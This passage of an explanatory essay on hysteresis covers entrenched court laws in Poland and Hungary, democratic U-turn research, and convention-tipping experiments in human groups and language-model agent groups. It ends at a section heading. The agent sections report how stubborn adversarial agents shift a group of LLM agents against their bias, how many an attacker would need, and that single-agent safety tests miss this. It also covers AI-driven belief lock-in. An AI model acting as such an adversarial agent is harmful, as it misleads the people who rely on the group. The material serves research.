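A parliament can normally repeal a law with the same majority that passed it, but in Poland and Hungary this stopped being true of some laws on courts and elections. The Polish government that passed them had a friendly president, and the Hungarian government had two thirds of the seats. To repeal the laws, their successors needed more votes than a normal election victory provides. Lawyers call this entrenchment. Researchers usually have to estimate thresholds from a model, but here the two constitutions state them.

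### Counting the gap in seats

The control here is the number of seats held by supporters of a disputed law. The Sejm, Poland's lower house, has 460 members, so 231 can pass the law if everyone votes. If the president signs whatever parliament passes, opponents can repeal the law once they have 231 seats, which leaves the supporters with 229. If the president sides with the supporters and vetoes the repeal, the opponents need three fifths of the votes, or 276, to override him, so the supporters must fall to 184 seats.

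Hungary's parliament has 199 members. If everyone is present, an ordinary law needs 100 votes, but a cardinal law needs two thirds, or 133, to be passed or amended.

| Type of law | Supporters can pass it with | Opponents can repeal it once supporters fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, president signs everything | 231 | 229 |
| Poland, president sides with supporters | 231 | 184 |
| Hungary, ordinary law | 100 | 99 |
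| Hungary, cardinal law | 133 | 66 |

Between the two numbers in each row, the law in force depends on who last had enough votes to change it. Dixit's firm faces a similar range of prices, but because of a sunk cost rather than a voting rule. Hungary's rule is formally equal because both sides need 133 votes, but the laws a party passed with 133 seats stay in force if it drops to 100.

### Poland: a majority, a president and a veto

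Poland's conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) won 235 seats in the Sejm in October 2015, four more than it needed for a majority. Its candidate, Andrzej Duda, had become president that August. Amending the constitution would have taken 307 votes in the Sejm, so PiS used ordinary laws and resolutions.

It started with the Constitutional Tribunal, whose 15 judges rule on whether laws are constitutional. The Sejm elects them by majority vote for nine-year terms. Shortly before the election, the outgoing Sejm had filled five seats, including two that would fall vacant only after its term ended. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm passed resolutions declaring their election void and chose five others, and Duda swore in four of them overnight. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had validly elected three of the original five, but PiS's choices had already been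 sworn in. As older judges' terms ended, PiS majorities replaced them until they had chosen the whole Tribunal.

PiS then turned to the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Fifteen of its members are judges, and other judges used to choose them. In July 2017, after large protests, Duda vetoed a bill that would have let the Sejm choose them. PiS had 235 seats, too few to override the veto, so it negotiated. In December he signed his own version, which still let the Sejm choose. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland’s president vetoes bill restoring courts’ independence* (2026), politicians alone picked the fifteen for the first time, and European courts criticised the change.

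In October 2023 PiS fell to 194 seats, and Donald Tusk formed a coalition from parties with 248. The coalition had enough votes to pass laws but was 28 short of the number needed to override a presidential veto. Upholding a veto takes 185 votes, so PiS could do it alone.

Duda could also refer a bill to the Tribunal before signing it. This was a stronger tool than the veto, because the Sejm can override a veto with a three-fifths majority but cannot override a referral. In 2024 he referred three bills that the coalition had passed, one on the judicial council and two on the Tribunal. Judges whom PiS had chosen would therefore decide whether parliament could reform their own court.

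In the presidential election of June 2025, Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backed, beat the coalition's candidate by about 370,000 votes out of some 20.8 million. If about 185,000 of Nawrocki's voters had backed his opponent, the coalition would probably have needed only 231 votes in the Sejm instead of 276.

On 19 February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a new bill that would have returned the choice of council members to judges. He called it "clearly unconstitutional" and said the government could use it to remove judges it feared. Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek called the veto "political in nature". Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026) reports that the president offered his own bill and did not rule out a referendum, and that the coalition intended to get round the veto. Under PiS's own law the Sejm chooses the fifteen, so a coalition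 with a majority there can choose people whom other judges have recommended. The next majority could ignore such recommendations.

On 30 November Nawrocki also vetoed a bill on the status of judges whom the council had nominated between 2018 and 2026. The government considers these judges illegitimately appointed, and Notes From Poland describes them that way in its headline, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). Nawrocki called the bill another step in the wrong direction, according to *Rządowe zmiany w sądach zawetowane. Prezydent powiedział „nie”* (2026), from the conservative outlet PCH24.pl. In Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some judges predicted that the veto would lead to a catastrophe and fines in the millions, while others thought the president had saved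 the courts from paralysis.

At the end of 2026, three years after PiS lost power, the coalition has the votes to pass its court laws but cannot bring them into force. The next parliamentary election is due in 2027, and President Nawrocki's term runs until 2030. The longer this takes, the more cases the disputed judges decide. A later parliament can settle the judges' status quickly, but it will also have to decide what happens to the divorces, convictions and inheritances that depend on their rulings.

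### Hungary: the same two thirds for everyone

Hungary's cardinal laws cover the courts, prosecutors, elections, local government, the police and parts of public finance, and can extend to family policy, churches, citizenship and the media, according to iDNES.cz's *Volby v Maďarsku 2026* (2026). Hungary already had such laws in the 1990s, but Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz used them much more after it and its ally won 263 of the then 386 seats in 2010. Fidesz wrote a new constitution and passed several hundred cardinal laws over the years, according to Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments", 2026).

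The justification for requiring a two-thirds majority to change the basic rules of the state is that it stops each new government from rewriting them in its own favour. This works when the two thirds that passed the rules included more than one camp. Fidesz wrote its constitution alone, and its opponents then needed two thirds to change it.

They also had to win a two-thirds majority under election rules that Fidesz had written. Of the 199 seats, 106 go to the candidates who come first in their districts, and a winner's surplus votes are added to their party's national list. In 2014 Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats needed for two-thirds, with about 45% of the list vote, because its opponents were divided. Under a proportional system, the same share would have given it about 90 seats.

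A government with a simple majority of, say, 110 seats could have run the ministries, but it would still have faced officials whom Fidesz had appointed to long terms. Constitutional judges serve 12 years, and the chief prosecutor serves nine and stays on until two thirds of parliament elect a successor. A Budget Council, which includes the heads of the central bank and the audit office, can block the budget. If parliament has not passed a budget by the end of March, the president may dissolve it.

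That did not happen, because the election rules favour the largest party. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 seats, eight more than two thirds, according to Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?*. This was enough to rewrite the constitution. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have needed votes from other parties to amend any cardinal law.

Tisza began in May with an amendment that bars anyone who has been prime minister for eight years from holding the post again. Time in office counts from May 1990, so the limit excludes Orbán. The draft also made it possible to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán created in 2023 and which had listed media outlets as threats to the country. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, it would also let the government dissolve the foundations that hold nearly twenty universities and take back state assets worth hundreds of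 billions of forints. Bayer (2026) notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the term limit will also apply to Magyar.

A second amendment, in the summer, provided for the removal of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz parliament had elected. It also limited members of parliament to 12 years, which would keep several prominent Fidesz politicians out of the next election. Constitutional judges would again have to retire at 70, which would remove four of the 15, including the court's president, Péter Polt. The court would regain its power to review budget laws, and a new office would fight corruption, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*.

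The obstacle was President Sulyok's signature on the amendment. His post is largely ceremonial, but he can send laws to the Constitutional Court, and Magyar accused Fidesz of having prepared such a challenge for him. Magyar said that if Sulyok did not sign, parliament would start proceedings to remove him and its speaker would sign in his place. Topky.sk reported a warning of serious constitutional chaos if Sulyok challenged his removal in court. Tisza also expected to put the amendment to a referendum.

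Tisza's later plans would change the thresholds themselves. Molnár reports that it wants far fewer cardinal laws, and that those on land, the central bank and the audit office are among the ones that would become ordinary laws. Within two years it also wants a more proportional election law, so that no single party is likely to win two thirds of the seats again. A party with 53% of the votes would then have about 106 seats, 27 short of two thirds. Future governments would need a two-thirds majority to change fewer laws, but that majority would be harder to reach. The remaining cardinal laws would therefore be harder to change, as would whatever Tisza had put in the constitution by then. Whether this restores democracy or entrenches a different party depends largely on how much of Tisza's constitutional text other parties have agreed to.

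### Repair by the rules or around them

A government that wants to restore the rule of law may find the lawful routes blocked, and taking an unlawful one damages the rule of law further. Poland's coalition faced this problem early in its term. In March 2024 the Sejm passed a resolution declaring that three of the Tribunal's members were not judges, and the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. PiS had used both methods in 2015 and 2016, when it voided the election of judges by resolution and left rulings unpublished.

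The coalition's defenders reply that the two cases differ in substance. The Tribunal had found in 2015 that three of the seats were already taken, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel with one of the disputed judges was not a tribunal established by law. In the defenders' view, the resolution only recorded what courts had already decided. They add that if a new government must obey every institution its predecessor captured, governments that break the rules gain an advantage over those that respect them.

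Critics answer that a majority in the Sejm should not decide which judges are legitimate, even when it is right about them. PiS also claimed to be correcting an illegal election of judges, and the Tribunal agreed with it on two of the five seats. The next majority will also consider some judges illegitimate, and it will be able to cite both PiS and the current majority as precedents.

In Hungary the lawful route was open, and the dispute was over how to use it. Human Rights Watch compared the summer amendment to measures from the Fidesz era, when that party used its two-thirds majority to take over key institutions. András Baka, a former president of Hungary's supreme court, defended the amendment. He said that a country with a functioning rule of law could not use such extraordinary measures, but that Hungary had become a captured state under Orbán and the measures were justified if they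 led to a new constitutional order. Baka had reason to oppose such measures, since Fidesz had cut short his term in 2011 after he expressed concern about its court reforms.

His condition is reasonable but hard to check in advance, since every government that removes its opponents' appointees promises something better afterwards. The measures themselves are easier to judge. The eight-year limit is a general rule that will one day remove Magyar too, whereas removing a named president does not constrain the party that ordered it. Once two thirds of parliament have removed one president, no later president can feel safe opposing a majority of that size. A referendum would make the removal more legitimate but would not protect the next president.

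### How often countries turn back

A larger set of cases comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg whose experts rate countries on many aspects of democracy. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched V-Dem's data from 1900 to 2022 for democratic turnarounds, episodes in which a country becomes markedly less democratic and then, as a reaction, more democratic again. They renamed these episodes U-turns in the version they published in 2025.

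They used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. A decline or a recovery counts if it totals at least 0.10, and the two belong to the same episode if the recovery starts within five years of the end of the decline. The turnaround is U-shaped if the country finishes within 0.10 of its starting level, J-shaped if it finishes more than 0.10 above that level, and L-shaped if it finishes more than 0.10 below it.

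Argentina has had all three. A coup in 1930 cut its score from 0.5 to 0.11, and the score had recovered only to 0.28 by 1933, which makes an L shape. After a coup in 1966 the score fell to 0.1, then reached 0.57 by 1974, which makes a U shape. The count excludes the junta that ruled from 1976 to 1983 because six years passed between the decline and the recovery, and the limit is five. The researchers call that limit arbitrary but defend it as about one election cycle.

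The researchers found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries, or 48% of the 204 declines that had ended. In the last 30 years of the data, the share was 70%. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country returned to roughly its old level or rose above it. In the version published in 2025, the figures rise to 102 turnarounds and 52% of declines.

These figures are less encouraging than they look. Another 40 declines were still under way, and if none of them reversed, the 48% would fall to 40%. More than half of the 98 episodes began in countries that were already autocracies, where a "restored" level may mean a return to a milder dictatorship. Several others were in European countries that Nazi Germany or its allies occupied and foreign armies freed, so those recoveries don't show what a parliament can undo by voting.

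V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief of January 2025, looks only at declines that began in democracies, of which there were 99 between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of the 99. In 46% of the 99, it broke down and then recovered, and the recovery usually started within about five years of the first decline. No democracy that broke down regained its old level if the decline had lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. The brief concludes that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after a decade.

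That conclusion may be too strong. Countries with independent courts and a united opposition tend to recover early, so the cases that last more than ten years are mostly those where resistance was weak from the start. That weakness, rather than the length of the decline, may be why recovery fails. Hungary is now a test, since Fidesz governed for 16 years before losing. If the country returns to its 2010 level of democracy, it will be a clear exception to the rule.

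*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) examined countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and found that nearly 90% failed to hold their regained level of democracy for even five years. It argues that this is partly because new governments are tempted to keep the powers their predecessors gathered. It names Poland among the recoveries that observers have overstated. This does not contradict Nord and colleagues, who measured whether countries recovered, not how long the recoveries lasted.

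All of this work depends on expert ratings. According to *Global Challenges to Democracy*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that the experts' standards may shift over time. If experts have become stricter, some recent declines and some of the recoveries are smaller than they appear.

### Has anyone tested for hysteresis?

A U-turn in the ratings does not show whether the path back differed from the path out. To find out, researchers would also have to measure a control, such as economic hardship or the share of voters who tolerate attacks on the courts, and compare its level when democracy broke down with its level when democracy returned. The works that apply this vocabulary to democracy have not done so.

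*Stability of democracies* (Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues, 2018) borrows the concept of basins of attraction and suggests feedbacks that might push a democracy out of one. For example, rich people may use their influence to reshape institutions in their favour, then use the money they gain to buy more influence. The article also cites a model in which societies with rigid traditions adapt too slowly to a changing environment and then collapse. The model has a folded surface much like the curve for lakes. The article offers these ideas as proposals for research and does not test them on the history of any democracy.

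*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) maps countries in two dimensions using V-Dem ratings for 1900 to 2021, with one axis running from autocracy to democracy, and measures how long each country stayed near the same point. Areas of the map where countries stayed for a long time resemble basins of attraction. The democratic basin lasted throughout the period, while another among colonies and monarchies disappeared by mid-century and an autocratic one formed later.

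Most changes from year to year were small, and a few were huge. Long periods without change were also more common than a steady yearly risk would produce. The number of years that a country stays put follows a power law with an exponent α of about 1, starting from a minimum of one year. The chance of staying longer than t years is then about

P(T > t) = 1/t

and a country that has already stayed for t years will stay for another s with probability t/(t + s). After four years without real change, the chance of four more is 50%, and after 16 years it is 80%.

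This fits V-Dem's warning about delay, but it has two possible explanations. Political systems may become harder to change as they age, or durable and fragile ones may have differed from the start, so that only the durable ones are left after 16 years. The study's simulation, in which countries wait for random periods and then make random jumps, reproduces how far 108 countries moved between 1990 and 2020. The simulation contains no tipping or return thresholds, so this match is not evidence for hysteresis.

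## Conventions in groups of people and of AI agents

Researchers can easily create a small convention in an experiment, such as a group's agreement on a name, and then try to overturn it, whereas nobody has measured both the tipping threshold and the return threshold of a democracy. In these experiments, they vary the share of participants who insist on a different convention whatever the others do. They have done this with groups of people and with groups of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one study of language models, they also removed the insistent participants and tried to return the groups to their original convention.

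### A committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members played in random pairs. Both partners saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Members did not know who their partner was or how many others were playing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Even so, every group quickly settled on a single name.

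Some members were confederates of the researchers. In most groups they entered nothing at first. Once the other members had settled on a name, the confederates all entered a different one until the game ended. Each of the five trials had two groups of the same size, one with less than 25% confederates and the other with at least 25%. The smaller minority failed in every trial, and by the last round only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over most of their group, including one that had only one more person than the minority that failed in the same trial.

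The threshold in these groups lay between 21%, the size of the largest minority that failed, and 25%, the size of the smallest that succeeded. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. Some earlier theoretical work had suggested that 10% might be enough, while studies of women in corporate leadership had put the figure at 30% to 40%. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person remembers the names that recent partners used and picks the most common one. A memory of about 12 meetings fits the participants' behaviour and gives a threshold of 24.2% in a large group. The threshold is a little over 10% if people remember four meetings and 40% if they remember 100, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

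The confederates kept using the new name until the experiment ended, so it did not test whether the name would have lasted without them. In the model it would, because once all members remember only the new name, none has a reason to use any other. The agreement is therefore an absorbing state, and bringing the old name back would require a new minority that insisted on it.

If the two names are equally good, however, this second minority needs to be only as large as the first, so undoing the change is no harder than causing it. The model still shows hysteresis, because removing the first minority does not restore the old name.

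The share of a group needed to change its convention is different if people prefer one of the names. Suppose that 60% of a person's recent partners said A and 40% said B, and that a match on A pays 1 and a match on B pays 2. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for B, so the person says B even though A is more common. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, less than 10% of a group could move it to a name that the others liked twice as much as the old one. Moving a group away from the name it preferred took more than 25%, though they describe the increase above 25% as marginal. A change to the preferred name is therefore harder to undo than a change away from it.

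Real agreements may also be less durable than the model suggests. Baronchelli, one of the experiment's authors, notes in his review *The emergence of consensus* that most models treat consensus as an absorbing state, which a group never leaves once it is reached, although small shocks often seem to shift a consensus in real societies. His examples include attitudes to unmarried couples living together, same-sex relationships and drugs.

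### A stronger and a weaker name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game. Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. In the tests of committed minorities, the agents chose between two letters, such as Q and M. Two agents at a time each picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. In most groups, an agent could see its last five games. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

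On their first move, the agents picked the two letters about equally often. Groups still settled on one letter more often than the other, because the models responded differently when the letters in an agent's history were swapped. For example, when agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had played M and then Q without matching their partner either time, they next chose M in 85% of cases. When they had played Q and then M without a match, they chose Q in only 45%. By the third game, this difference had raised the overall share of M from 51% to 56%, and further games increased the lead. The researchers call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

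They then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. Overturning the strong letter took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B left the weak letter, Q, for the strong one, M, without any committed agents, so a group pushed from M to Q would have gone back by itself.

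These thresholds also depend on how long the researchers waited. For most models, a minority counted as successful only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority that needed more time would have counted as a failure. As in the experiment with people, the committed agents stayed to the end.

### Fifty agents that see one another's opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did withdraw the committed agents. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50 agents. Some pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, and a few were trivial, such as cats and dogs.

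Each agent in a group supports one of the two opinions. At every step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of all the other agents' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, even of their own last answer, and the prompt offers no reward for agreeing.

The state of the group is m, the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −0.4 if 15 agents out of 50 support A and 35 support B. The probability that an agent picks A turned out to follow nearly the same curve for almost all models and pairs:

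P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, they choose at random. The number h measures the model's own bias and is positive if the bias favors A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks A about 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but about 3% of the time when they all support B.

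A large group is at rest when the share of agents choosing A equals the share already supporting it. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, where m is the magnetisation and h the external field. For β = 2 and h = 0.1 it has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The outer two are stable, and the middle one separates their basins of attraction. If more than about 60% of the agents in a large group start with B, about 97% therefore end up supporting B, even though every agent leans slightly towards A.

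### How much bias a group can resist

If the bias is strong enough, the state opposed to it disappears. To find the limit, solve the equation for h:

h = arctanh(m)/β − m

This gives the bias at which a group would rest at any given m. For a group that supports B against a bias towards A, m is negative and h is positive. The largest such h is where the slope of the right-hand side is zero:

1/[β(1 − m²)] − 1 = 0, so m = −√(1 − 1/β)

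If β is 1 or less, there is no such point with a positive h, and the group has only one resting state. Otherwise, putting this m back into the equation gives the limit

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The limit is 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a majority can withstand a stronger bias when agents conform more strongly.

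De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each model and pair and compared the bias with this limit. The bias was below the limit for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To test the limit directly, they took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the opinion that the model was biased against. The limit correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed with that opinion from those where they went back to the other one.

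They closely examined one pair of opinions, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running Gemma 3 27B always moved to self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each opinion, and when 90% did, almost all runs ended with biological sex classification. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting point, so the effect depends on the model as well as the subject.

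The study calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Such a group isn't necessarily harmful, since the definition covers one that ends up supporting dogs when its model prefers cats. Even on the political pairs, the model's usual answer only reflects its bias and may not be what people want from it.

The shares of affected pairs are also less robust than the shape of the curve. The curve kept its shape across all five prompt wordings the researchers tried, but a change of wording could move a pair across the limit. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models. It is hard to know whether agents with a real task and more step-by-step reasoning would conform as much.

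### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

The next experiment added agents that never changed their opinion. For the gender pair, 35 of these stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and argued for the opinion the model disfavoured. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn ones left. For renewable and non-renewable energy, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents, more than four for each ordinary one. The group changed its opinion while they were present but returned to renewable energy once they were gone.

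To measure both thresholds for the gender pair, the researchers started with 30 stubborn agents for one opinion, reduced them to none, added stubborn agents for the other opinion until there were 30, and then reversed these steps. The group switched at different points in the two directions, which produced a hysteresis loop like that of iron in a changing magnetic field. Across the models and pairs, the switching points were close to those the equation predicts.

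Part of the loop's width may come from delay, however, because the group had 50 steps to adjust after each change in the number of stubborn agents before the measurements began. If a step means one agent's turn, as it does elsewhere in the paper's methods, each of the 50 agents had about one turn on average. Garbe's slow ice-sheet runs had the same problem. Separate evidence that delay does not explain the whole loop is that the gender group did not return to its earlier convention after the stubborn agents left.

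### Does "irreversibly" fit?

According to the abstract, small numbers of adversarial agents can "irreversibly" shift a group. The sweep is evidence against irreversibility, because enough stubborn agents on the other side brought the group back.

In the plain equation, an outside push can be added to h, with a minus sign if it works against the bias. At β = 2, a group that follows its bias switches when the total falls below −0.27, and it switches back when the total rises above 0.27. If h is 0.1, moving the group against its bias takes a push of 0.37. The group does not return when that push ends, and bringing it back takes a push of 0.17 in the opposite direction.

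These figures are a calculation from the equation, not measurements, and stubborn agents are not quite the same as a constant push. They add their opinion to the list that the others see, and in doing so they dilute the opinions already on it. If there are z stubborn agents per ordinary agent, the methods section of De Marzo and colleagues gives

m_total = (m + zs)/(1 + z)

where s is 1 or −1, depending on which opinion the stubborn agents support. The ordinary agents respond to m_total instead of m. Solving this version at β = 2 gives lower thresholds with the same pattern:

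| Bias h | Push against the bias | Push back | Stubborn agents per 100 others, against the bias | Stubborn agents per 100 others, to bring the group back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 28 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | none | 54 | none |

With no bias, pushing the group away takes as many stubborn agents as bringing it back, as with Centola's equally good names. As the bias grows, pushing the group away takes more agents and bringing it back takes fewer, until at h = 0.3 the group returns by itself. For a group of 50 with h = 0.1, an attacker would need 15 stubborn agents to push the group away, and a defender would need 6 to bring it back.

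This helps only if people want the group to follow its bias. If the agents have a bad habit and their operators have steered the group away from it, an attacker would need 6 agents to bring the habit back, and the operators would then need 15 to remove it again. In this model, a change is hard to undo when it goes the way the agents were already leaning.

A group that has settled against its bias will also eventually leave that state on its own, because an agent facing a unanimous majority still disagrees about 3% of the time at β = 2 and h = 0.1, and the majority collapses if enough agents happen to disagree at once. The state is therefore metastable rather than absorbing. But the wait grows roughly as e^(0.158N), where N is the number of agents, so adding ten agents makes it almost five times as long.

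A calculation from the same choice rule gives an average wait of about 500 rounds for 20 agents, 54,000 for 50, and 140 million for 100, where each agent answers once per round on average. If every agent answered once a minute, these waits would be about eight hours, five weeks and 270 years. The estimate depends heavily on how often an agent contradicts a unanimous group. If agents do so less often than the fitted 3% of the time, the wait is longer. If a model never does so, a unanimous group is in an absorbing state, which means it stays unanimous permanently.

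A large group will therefore not leave this state by chance in any useful time, but its operators may be able to reset it. The agents have no memory, so only the list of current opinions keeps the group there. An operator who controls the list can erase it and restart from an even split, and the group will then follow its bias. This is not possible if the agents belong to many different owners or post on a public site. A reset also helps only if someone notices the problem. Each agent still gives its usual answer when asked alone, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, so a safety test of single agents would not reveal the problem.

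So the shift is irreversible in practice for some people and easy to reverse for others. "Small numbers" also needs a qualification, because the researchers report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents are enough for some pairs, but stubborn agents made up 41% of everyone present in their main demonstration.

### Beliefs that pass between people and a language model

A group can also keep a belief because its members mistake their own opinions for new evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens between people and language models. Companies train models on what people write, people adopt some of what they read in the models' answers, and companies then train new models on what those people write.

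They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs holds a "dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Their mathematical section defines it more strictly, as the *irreversible* entrenchment of a belief. Their hypothesis adds that the belief will be false and hard to change with opposing evidence. Each version requires stronger evidence than the one before.

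The mathematical model has N agents, one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each keeps taking measurements that contain random errors. At every step, the people report their current estimates and their confidence in them to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. The people then combine that result with their own measurements. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

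The AI gives each person's report a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means full trust, and 0 means that the report is ignored. When the AI broadcasts one unit of confidence, each person takes up λ₂ of it. On the way back, the AI adds up λ₁ times what each of the N − 1 people now holds. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies recycled confidence by

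(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

This product is a loop gain, with a threshold at 1. Old opinions gain weight on each trip if it is above 1, but if it is below 1 they fade and the shared estimate approaches the truth. At 1.1, an early error has about 13,800 times its original weight after 100 trips. The weight of the genuine measurements grows only in proportion to their number, so the group becomes very sure of an estimate that is almost certainly wrong.

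With 100 people, trust of only 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues caution that a large group will not necessarily cross it, because people and systems tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

Their proof allows trust to change over time only if the product stays above the threshold of 1, so it does not settle whether the belief would survive a loss of trust. Under the model's equations, the belief would fade. If the product falls to 0.9, recycled confidence shrinks by a tenth on each trip while new measurements keep arriving. Confidence that built up over 100 trips at 1.1 would be back near its original size after about 90 trips at 0.9, and the shared estimate would then approach the truth.

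This is slow recovery, not hysteresis, because the belief becomes entrenched when the product is above 1 and starts to dissolve when it is below 1. The evidence needed for recovery is never lost, because each person's own measurements average out to the true value and only the combined estimate goes wrong. (The theorem is printed with the symbol for the private estimate, but its proof concerns the combined one.) To produce hysteresis, the model would need another feedback, such as people trusting the AI more because it agrees with them.

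### Evidence from simulated users and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a hundred agents running GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions based on posts from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme of the scale. But the agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and the authority never brought in outside evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can narrow opinion when people have no other information.

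To study real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree of topics. They measured variety by how large a branch of the tree was needed to contain both concepts in a pair. Their main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

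If people's ideas were narrowing, variety in their messages should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger result comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from more recent users, the trend in variety should turn downwards at the switch. On the main measure, it did at all three switches in the data, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them.

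The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the trend did not come from a change in who used the site. All six measures of variety fell after a switch, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers consider the evidence early and say they are not certain why the drops occur. A version switch can coincide with other changes, and the new version may have suited some uses better than others. GPT-4 data are also missing for four months of the year.

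Even a well-established drop would not be enough to show lock-in. A person who asks about fewer subjects has not necessarily adopted the chatbot's beliefs, and those beliefs may be true. The logs also contain no data on people after they stopped using the chatbot, so they can't be used to tell whether or how the drop reverses.

Qiu and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users. To test for lock-in, the researchers would also have to switch the extension off and keep tracking the users' beliefs. If the beliefs gradually returned to what they were before, the effect would be slow recovery. If they stabilised at a new position, the researchers could introduce opposing evidence and measure how much it took to bring them back.

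## Human skill after AI takes over the work

People who stop using an AI system may find that they can no longer do the work they gave it. If ordinary practice gradually brings the skill back, this is slow recovery. But if practice only works for people who still have enough skill, anyone below that level is in a trap, and taking the AI away does not bring their skill back. Several recent models contain such a trap. The measurements come mainly from doctors and students, and researchers have seldom taken the AI away and tested people again.

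### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and others (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and looked only at the colonoscopies that doctors did without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

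Other causes might explain the drop in detection rates. The study had no comparison group, and the mix of patients may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The drop was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and others took this as a sign that AI affects even highly skilled doctors, but a centre that happened to have three unusually good months would tend to return to its usual rate anyway.

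Judging by the totals, doctors used AI in 734 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies, a little over half. The study therefore measured how they worked without AI while they were still used to having it. It has no data on doctors who had given it up.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

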